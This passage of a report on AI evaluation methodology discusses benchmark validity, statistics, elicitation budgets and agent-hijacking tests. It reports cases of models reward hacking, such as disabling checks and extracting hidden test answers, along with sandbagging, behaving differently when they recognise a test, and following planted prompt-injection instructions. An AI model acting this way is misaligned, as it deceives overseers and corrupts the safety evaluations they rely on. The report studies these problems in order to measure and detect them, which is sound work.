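A faulty test can fail a model that finds its own working solution but pass one that remembers the original programmers' solution. Near the top of the rankings, a higher score may therefore partly reflect a better memory. But in July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute still named the benchmark among the standard tests that people often use to assess models.

To avoid such problems, the Network advises evaluators to inspect questions by hand, check that the benchmark isn't saturated, and reduce contamination by keeping questions or answers private. However, outsiders can't search a private benchmark for faulty questions, so they have to trust its owner.

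### Refusals and single questions

To test a model's behaviour, someone first has to decide what good behaviour is, whereas a programming problem has a right answer. According to Anthropic's paper of 13 November 2026 on building safety evaluations, such a test checks whether the model did the right thing given a particular input. The input may be an openly harmful request, but it may also come from someone who means no harm and could still be harmed, such as a person asking how much of a drug to take.

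Counting refusals is a poor measure of safety, because refusing can itself do harm. A person who asks about suicide may need sympathy and help finding human support. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's view that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" when a user is in crisis. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details that would make an attack easier. Testing this requires subject experts, because a programmer may not know which details those are.

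Single-question tests have a different weakness, because people often get harmful help from a model gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent on its own, but the whole conversation shows someone preparing a romance scam. Anthropic therefore recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

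This rule makes a large difference to the score. If a model had a 2% chance of giving a bad reply at each turn, independently of the others, it would score 98% on single questions but pass only 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%, of ten-turn conversations. The chance of a bad reply probably rises as the conversation goes on if the user keeps pushing. A simulated user may also be more polite, more persistent or less inventive than a real fraudster. For this reason, the Singapore institute recommends comparing artificial test data with records of real users.

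Grading the answers can introduce further errors. Anthropic warns that AI graders may prefer longer responses, favour models from their own developer, or rate a reply as safe because it contains a warning, even when dangerous instructions come straight after it. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already warned that many sets of tests were of limited use for judging what models can do or how safe they are.

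Even when a test is marked accurately, it can overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use. OpenAI found, to its surprise, that models which often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty after Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions in a real cybersecurity incident. It recreated the situation in a simulation and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Every time they did so, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was reasonably cautious about applying the result to the real world, because the models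 might behave better if they believed the victims were real, and this experiment can't establish whether they would.

### What ten attempts can show

Some of the most important tests produce very little data, because each attempt is long and expensive. In UK AISI's cyber range, for example, a model has to take over a practice company network from start to finish. Two of the results are three completions in ten attempts and six in ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck.

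The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much uncertainty a small sample leaves. If a model succeeds in a proportion *p* of *n* attempts, the interval runs between the two values of

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) )] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten, *p* is 0.3 and the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, which gives about 11% to 60%. The table adds some other cases, of which the last two are hypothetical.

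| Successes | Attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 30 | 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 60 | 100 | 50% to 69% |

The intervals for three and six successes overlap widely, but overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are the same. If the true success rate were the same in both sets of attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 attempts overall. UK AISI would need about 42 attempts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

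The first row may matter most for a safety decision. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of more than one in four, which is far too high if the task is taking over a company.

The Wilson interval covers only random variation between repeated attempts under the same conditions. It doesn't account for how the result might change with a different network, a larger computing budget or a security team that actively defends against the attack. Running ten thousand attempts would make the interval very narrow, but it still wouldn't account for those changes.

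### From the model to the system

The results of Hong's trial depended heavily on who was using the model. Risks also depend heavily on the software around a model, so we can learn little about a product by testing only the model it is built on. A company might add its own documents, a filter, access to customer accounts and a memory of earlier conversations. The filter may block dangerous answers that the model would have given, while the account access may turn a harmless mistake into a payment to the wrong person.

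The Singapore AI Safety Institute explains that the risks change with how a model is used. A general-purpose model might make up a historical fact, while a customer-service agent might claim to have completed a refund that it never processed. Some failures, such as a tool returning garbled data or no longer working, can't occur when the model is tested alone, without tools.

The institute therefore recommends testing the system as users reach it, with the same tools, filters and memory, but keeping the test away from live accounts. The questions should also match the job. To test a system that writes medical notes, evaluators should use summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients rather than multiple-choice questions. They should compare an agent's actions with its report of them. If private data leaks, they should test the parts separately to find out whether the leak came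 from a tool or from the final answer, since the two need different fixes.

Experience in Singapore supports this advice. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's main report on the pilot, *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), explains that participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. Most often they wrote test questions for the particular use. This shows what practitioners found suitable, but not that their tests caught more failures.

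Results from tests of whole systems, such as a hospital's note-writer and a bank's chatbot, are hard to compare. A developer also can't test every product that other companies will build on its model. Tests of the model itself are still necessary for dangerous skills, particularly when the model is open-weight and an attacker can remove the rest of the system. But a good result for the model isn't enough to clear a product built on it.

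### Does every test need a risk model?

A risk model, or threat model, describes how the ability a test measures could lead to the harm people fear. For hacking, it might specify who the attacker is, how they get into a network, what the AI does for them there, and how they turn control of the network into money or damage.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that designers of dangerous-capability tests should start from such a model. Suppose, for example, that a criminal has a 20% chance of getting into a company's network, a 30% chance of then taking it over, and a 50% chance of collecting a ransom after that. The chance of the whole attack succeeding is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%. If an AI system doubles the chance of a takeover to 60%, the total also doubles, to 6%. But if defenders catch nearly everyone at the first step, the same improvement adds almost nothing to the total.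 A test of the takeover step alone would give the same score in both cases.

A risk model also helps to decide in advance what score is too high. Without one, thresholds can look arbitrary. Ho and Berg found that for a bioweapons planning exercise, Anthropic had set one of its thresholds for significant extra risk at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't said whether they could.

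*Declare and Justify* (2024) similarly calls for developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of any safety plan. Anthropic now does some of this in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which describes specific pathways by which a misaligned model could cause harm and uses them to argue for an overall level of risk. The argument includes the claim that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which is hard to test because a model could cause harm through a pathway nobody has thought of.

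The main reason not to demand a risk model for every test is that requiring a known path to harm would discourage searches for unexpected failures. OpenAI's automated searches for misbehaviour are useful partly because the searching agents can find failures that nobody described beforehand. The requirement would also fit badly with tests meant to compare models or follow general progress. The Network accepts comparison as a legitimate aim. It suggests drawing on threat models, expert advice and knowledge of how people will use the model when a benchmark is only indirectly related to what the evaluator wants to know.

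Risk models can also be wrong. In a study that accompanied Hong's trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill, but it was much easier than they thought. A risk model based on those expectations would have been wrong about which steps are obstacles.

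France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to first ask what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An exploratory test can be worth running by this standard even without a path to harm, since a strange result may be reason enough to investigate further. But a developer that cites a score as grounds for releasing a model is making a claim about harm, so it needs to explain how the score bears on that harm and which steps it has assumed rather than tested.

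## How much effort should go into drawing out what a model can do?

A developer that cites a low score as evidence of safety assumes that the evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can. Trying to do this is called elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include writing better instructions, connecting tools, generating several answers and picking the best one, and having copies of the model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

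A score therefore describes a model together with its harness, settings and budget. The settings include how long the model reasons before it answers. The budget is usually a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. An agent that reaches the limit has to stop, and its failure looks the same in the results as that of an agent that lacked the ability to do the task. OpenAI reports that switching to Anthropic's Claude Code harness changed both the score and the cost on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research.

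### What a bigger budget buys

UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. OpenAI cites the institute's finding that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could.

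Later work by the institute showed that some models do level off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing a large share of the steps.

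On the other benchmarks, the benefit of going beyond the usual budget varied a lot:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points, or points for HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
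| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. HealthBench scores rose almost not at all with about 600 times as many tokens. UK AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models.

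Newer models usually make better use of a large token budget, so testing with a small one can also make AI progress look slower than it is. UK AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that would take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. Over the past year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

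The rules for submitting answers also affect a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and gave credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 9.3 percentage points when the model got no feedback, and 25.2 when it could see whether each answer was correct. Someone with an ordinary question has no answer key, so the second figure would be a poor guide to how much help they would get. But a hacker often finds out at once whether an attack worked. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a method can do well when one correct answer among many is enough and badly when answers must be reliably correct.

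Evaluators can also spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget for Humanity's Last Exam into ten separate attempts, the average success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse, presumably because each attempt had too few tokens for the harder problems.

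### Different claims need different set-ups

OpenAI's guidance from May 2026 distinguishes three kinds of claim. For each, it recommends a set-up and lists what the report should explain.

| Claim | Set-up | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest performance: the model can do this task | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Why the set-up is a fair stand-in for that user, and what it cost |
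| Controlled comparison: model A is better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | The shared set-up and its known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards would stop this attacker | The strongest credible attack within that attacker's means | Which safeguards were on, and how much effort the attack took |

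Problems arise when readers use a result to support a claim it wasn't designed for. In its regular estimates of hacking ability, for example, the AI Security Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do, but it wants figures it can compare across models, and without the limit the models would succeed so often that it couldn't calculate how long a task they can manage. This makes sense for tracking progress, but a minister who wants to know the worst a model could do needs a different test.

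METR's estimates of task length are also used to compare models. METR uses the same tasks and scoring for every model, with a small set of harnesses, and it retested models when it moved to new evaluation software. For safeguards, OpenAI instead recommends matching the test to the adversary. UK AISI's experts built a custom harness to strengthen their jailbreak of GPT-5.5, as a skilled attacker might. A test using only simple prompts would have supported a much narrower claim about the safeguards. OpenAI adds that giving the attackers too large a budget could exaggerate the danger.

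OpenAI asks outside evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable, since many customers use the models that way and evaluators can still try a stronger harness. OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. It has an interest in that choice, because it presumably develops Codex and its models to work well together, and a rival's model may do worse in Codex than in its own developer's harness. In a test of dangerous skills, a developer might instead prefer a weak harness, which could keep its model below a threshold.

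Even so, there is a good case for a common harness. If each model runs in different software, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the software. OpenAI says that building the ideal harness for every model and task is impractical at present, and outsiders can at least inspect an open-source one. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness, built with UK AISI's Inspect software, for all the models in their main experiment. Evaluators with enough resources could run each model in both a neutral harness and the one its developer recommends, then publish both scores. If the two harnesses ranked the models differently, readers would know not to rely much on either ranking.

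### Tuning a test without inflating the score

Evaluators who try many prompts and settings may also make a model look better than it is. To avoid this, the Network's best-practice guide recommends dividing the test questions into three sets that don't overlap.

1. The evaluators take a few questions, usually two to five, as an exploratory set. They read the model's answers closely and try out different instructions by hand. With four questions, they might discover that the model misunderstands the task or answers in the wrong format.
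2. They put most of the questions, typically 70 to 80%, into a tuning set. With 146 questions here, they can vary the prompts, the reasoning effort and other settings, and see what each change does to the score.
3. They keep the remaining 20 to 30%, in this case 50 questions, as an evaluation set. Nobody looks at these during tuning. Once the settings are final, the evaluators run the model on them and report that score.

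Throughout, they record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and why they chose the final ones. The percentages are only a rule of thumb. The Network notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so someone with thousands of questions can tune on a much smaller share.

The split prevents overfitting, which here means choosing settings that happen to suit particular questions and mistaking the resulting score for ability. For example, suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Chance alone will make some prompts look better than others. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If these chance errors are independent across prompts, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. On 50 new questions, that prompt would average 50%.

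Outsiders also need the record of settings because trying 200 prompts gives a model many more chances to get a high score by luck than trying two. UK AISI has its researchers report experiments that didn't improve a score, mainly so that their colleagues don't repeat them.

Setting questions aside prevents an inflated score, but using fewer questions for the final score makes it less certain. A score of 50% on 50 questions, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 63%. The procedure is also hard to apply to some of the most important tests. The Last Ones is a single practice network, so an evaluator who tunes a harness on it has no untouched part left for the final score. UK AISI has a second network, but building a new one for every round of testing would be expensive. The Network's guide leaves most of the problems specific to agents to other documents.

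### Attackers who keep trying

A security test has the same problem because its result depends on how hard the attackers try. Evaluators test for agent hijacking by counting how often an agent carries out instructions that attackers have planted in what it reads.

An early demonstration came from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase wasn't due to overfitting. Someone who tested only the existing attacks would have thought the model was fairly secure.

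*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

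Despite the 0.5% rate, the participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Both figures may overstate the danger from real attackers, who usually can't see an agent's earlier conversation as the participants could. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results, and most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off.

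The competition also showed why evaluators can't just reuse a list of old attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. For instance, none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a test made up of those attacks would have given it a perfect score.

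The newest figures come from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that use web browsers. When the researchers reused fixed attacks, the attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. When software could revise each attack after a failure, for up to 64 attempts, the range was 30.66% to 95.41%. The software got detailed feedback on why each attempt had failed, which a real attacker might not have. But the gap is so large that the results for fixed attacks are a poor guide to how the agents would cope with a persistent attacker.

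Chen and colleagues also found that some models could recognise planted instructions when asked to look for them, but still followed them while doing a task for a user. Testing whether a model can detect an attack therefore doesn't show whether it will resist one.

### What a success costs

Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of working. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of succeeding at least once. If each attempt costs 50 dollars, an attacker who keeps going until one works will need 20 attempts and spend 1,000 dollars on average.

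If each attempt at an attack costs 50 dollars and has a 5% chance of working, a success costs 1,000 dollars on average. An attacker who spends 1,000 dollars still has a 36% chance of getting nothing, and would need 59 attempts, or 2,950 dollars, for a 95% chance of success. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. Even with a 5% success rate, 1,000 dollars is very little to a criminal who expects a ransom of a million.

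These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. But the attacker may learn from failures, as the software in Chen's study did, which raises the chance with each attempt. Defenders may also notice the early attempts and block the attacker, which lowers it.

The attack's chance of success may also differ between targets. If it never works on half of them and works 10% of the time on the other half, the average is still 5%. But 20 attempts on a randomly chosen target would have only a 44% chance of succeeding at least once, because more attempts don't help against the resistant half.

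Something similar happened in CAISI's early tests, where the average success rate across five hijacking tasks rose from 57% on the first attempt to 80% after 25 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual rate was lower because some tasks were much harder than others, which is a good reason to report each task separately. It also matters which tasks are hard, since sending a harmless email is much less serious than handing over a user's files.

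The 2026 competition shows a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If participants had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Uneven effort probably explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others. Someone deciding whether to use the model would find it more useful to know which 13 scenarios were broken than to know the average success rate.

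### When to stop

In principle, evaluators can stop when more effort no longer improves the score. McFadyen and colleagues measured this by comparing the score at the full budget *B* with the score at half of it:

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log<sub>10</sub> 2,

where *y* is the score in percentage points. The result estimates how much the score would rise if the budget grew tenfold at the same pace. A model that scores 60% with 50 million tokens and 63% with 100 million has a *g* of about 10 points, so it is still improving. McFadyen and colleagues treated anything below 1 point as levelling off. Even then, a better harness might start the score rising again.

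For a safety decision, the evaluators also need to decide whom they are worried about. UK AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. For amateurs, a test with a modest budget and an ordinary harness may be the most realistic. For a foreign intelligence service, the evaluators should probably push the model as far as their budget allows, and treat the result as a minimum if the score is still rising when they stop. The gap between the two cases may narrow as tokens get cheaper, because an attack that only a government can afford today may come within a criminal's budget.

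Many outside evaluators can't afford the largest budgets, or don't have time to use them in the week or so they often get. UK AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result for a given test, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. The Network says it is an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. In the meantime, an evaluator with little money could run fewer tasks at a larger budget. The score would have a wider margin of error, but fewer failures would be due to the model running out of tokens.

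## What if the model cheats on the test or recognises it?

Elicitation gives a model tools, time and repeated attempts. A capable model may use them to get round the task instead of doing it, or it may work out that the task is a test and change its behaviour.

Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend, such as finding the answers online. It usually raises the score, so the model looks more capable than it is. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers the score. Evaluation awareness means that the model recognises it is being tested. This may not affect a capability score, but a model that behaves more carefully in tests will look better than it would in use.

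If reward hacking inflates a score for dangerous skills, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. Sandbagging and evaluation awareness are more worrying, because they could lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it appeared in tests. But a model that cheats in tests may also take shortcuts in real use, so reward hacking can be a warning about its behaviour even when it makes its skill score unreliable.

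### How often models cheat

CAISI searched its old test transcripts with an AI tool and found that some models had obtained information that gave away the solution. Others had satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the intended task (Hamin and Edelman, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, December 2025).

On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model had searched the internet for answers. On SWE-bench Verified, models looked up newer versions of the software in 0.1% of runs and disabled the checks that would have failed their work in 0.2%. Models cheated in 4.8% of runs on an internal test that asked them to exploit a particular weakness in a server. Some crashed the server instead and got credit for it.

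UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. The institute defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking its rules to reach the goal, with or without intent to deceive. All five models in its analysis of cyber tests did this. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, so UK AISI thinks that how developers train a model matters a good deal.

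UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and it knows of no successful cheating in them. This is good evidence against obvious cheating, but the reviewers would miss cheating that left no clear traces.

Clearer rules may reduce cheating. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research, agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. UK AISI's tasks also had rules, but models still tried to cheat in roughly one run in ten. The two projects used different tasks, so it is hard to say how much the wording of the rules affected the amount of cheating.

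### How one scoring rule turned 11 hours into 270

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, shows how much damage cheating can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

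To estimate this, METR runs the agent on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = σ(*β*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)),

where *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI used to compare models. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

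GPT-5.4 was an early case in which cheating inflated a test result. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it found a way to reveal information about the hidden tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

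| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

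A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the estimate moves so far. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and honestly solves 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 10 hours. Now suppose the model also got the answer by cheating on another 35% of the 16-hour tasks. If those count as successes, its success rate on the 16-hour tasks rises to 75%, and the curve doesn't fall to 50% until 256 hours, which is far longer than any task the model was tested on.

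METR's real data also include few very long tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed some tasks that were easy to reward-hack. But according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer. Marking a handful of runs differently can therefore change the whole result.

Each of the three methods has a flaw. Marking cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes gives the model credit for exploiting mistakes in the test.

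*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) rejects one defence of that last approach, that a success counts however the agent achieved it, because a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. For dangerous skills, whether a success counts should probably depend on the shortcut. A model that breaks in by a route the testers overlooked has still broken in, and a real attacker could do the same, whereas a model that finds the answer key has relied on something that exists only in the test.

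METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own numbers, which METR could do little to check with its main test.

### Good behaviour in an obvious test

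Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 had a much neater result, but it is also hard to interpret. The model scored 99.6% even though Apollo had indicated to it that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that it also scored 100% in two other sandbagging tests. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks. By contrast, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* lists sandbagging to avoid losing capabilities among GPT-5's behaviours.

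Apollo also read GPT-5.5's reasoning. The model showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to fail, and in 0% of the counterfactuals, where it had no such reason. In some of its reasoning, it explicitly called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". Across all of Apollo's tests, the rate was 22.1%, compared with 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

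The good score therefore has two possible explanations, and both would produce the same answers. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, in which case it would do its best in a real situation too. Or it may have recognised the test and done what it expected the testers to want, and might act differently if it believed the threat to its abilities was real.

The model got only 0.4% of the answers wrong. Even if all the errors came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, it would still have been right in about 99.2% of those. The model therefore also did well when it didn't mention a test, which makes the innocent explanation more likely, unless it sometimes recognised the test without writing that down.

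The contrast between 52% and 0% also points to a problem with the design of such tests. The reason to fail presumably helped the model recognise the test, but Apollo can't remove it because there would then be nothing to test.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change whether the model believes it is in a test while keeping the incentive the same. One way is to write part of the model's reasoning for it, with or without remarks about a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results from such research. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that awareness of being tested had little effect on how open-weight models behaved in benchmarks. But Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions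 when they reasoned about being in a test. The last result is the most relevant to Apollo's test because it concerns hidden misbehaviour. But the effect seems to vary between models and tasks, so the result doesn't settle the question for GPT-5.5.

Evaluators may also decide not to assess a model that is strongly aware of being tested. This awareness was one of Apollo's reasons for not formally assessing Claude Opus 4.6, according to a forum post by Igor Ivanov that quotes the model's system card.

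### When a model says less

Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of Apollo's alignment test samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. (These figures aren't comparable with the 52% from the single sandbagging test.) The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned them less often.

METR has a similar worry about misbehaviour in general. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported them, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, because those models may have learned to evade detection. It thinks a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do that.

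Some evidence suggests that a model can respond to being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on made-up documents about how evaluations work. The models then got safer scores on safety benchmarks without ever saying that they were being tested. Real descriptions of safety tests are common on the internet, so ordinary training might have a similar effect, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

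*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines unverbalised awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but doesn't cause the model to write anything acknowledging it. Since nobody can see that state in an ordinary model's text, the researchers set out to build a model that adds a particular marker to its reply whenever it believes it is in a test, but never mentions the test in words. The marker means nothing to anyone who doesn't know the code, but the researchers can use it to see when the model has recognised a test. They can then check whether a detection method finds the same cases without using the marker.

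The weakness is that someone trained this awareness signal into the model. A method that finds it might miss awareness that arises by itself in a commercial model, because that awareness could take a different form inside the network.

### Catching a model that fails on purpose

Sandbagging is hard to detect from answers alone because a deliberate mistake looks like an ordinary one. Psychologists have a similar problem with patients who exaggerate memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries to adapt their solution. Someone guessing on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is about one in 7,000. A person who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

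This didn't work on the small language models in the study. When told to underperform, they tended to favour answers in certain positions, whatever the question, which lowers a score towards chance but not below it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows up by shuffling the answers to expose such habits, but acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern of answers as well as a plausible score. Both studies used small models that had been told to fail, so they reveal little about how a leading model would underperform without being told to.

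*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tests how well people can detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. One team trains some models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, and another team tries to tell them apart from normal ones. With the password, a sandbagging model must do at least 10 percentage points better on at least one task, which ensures that it has a hidden ability. Wrongly flagging normal models counts against the second team. The exercise can measure how often a detection method is right, which is impossible with a commercial model because nobody knows whether it is sandbagging. But the paper calls its models an imperfect proxy, since they underperform because they were trained to, not to achieve a goal of their own.

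### Reading what the model did

Researchers at UK AISI, CAISI, METR, RAND and three other organisations have agreed on a procedure for examining transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining the purpose, organising the records, reading some of them, narrowing the question, building an automated scanner, checking it against human judgements, and only then analysing the results.

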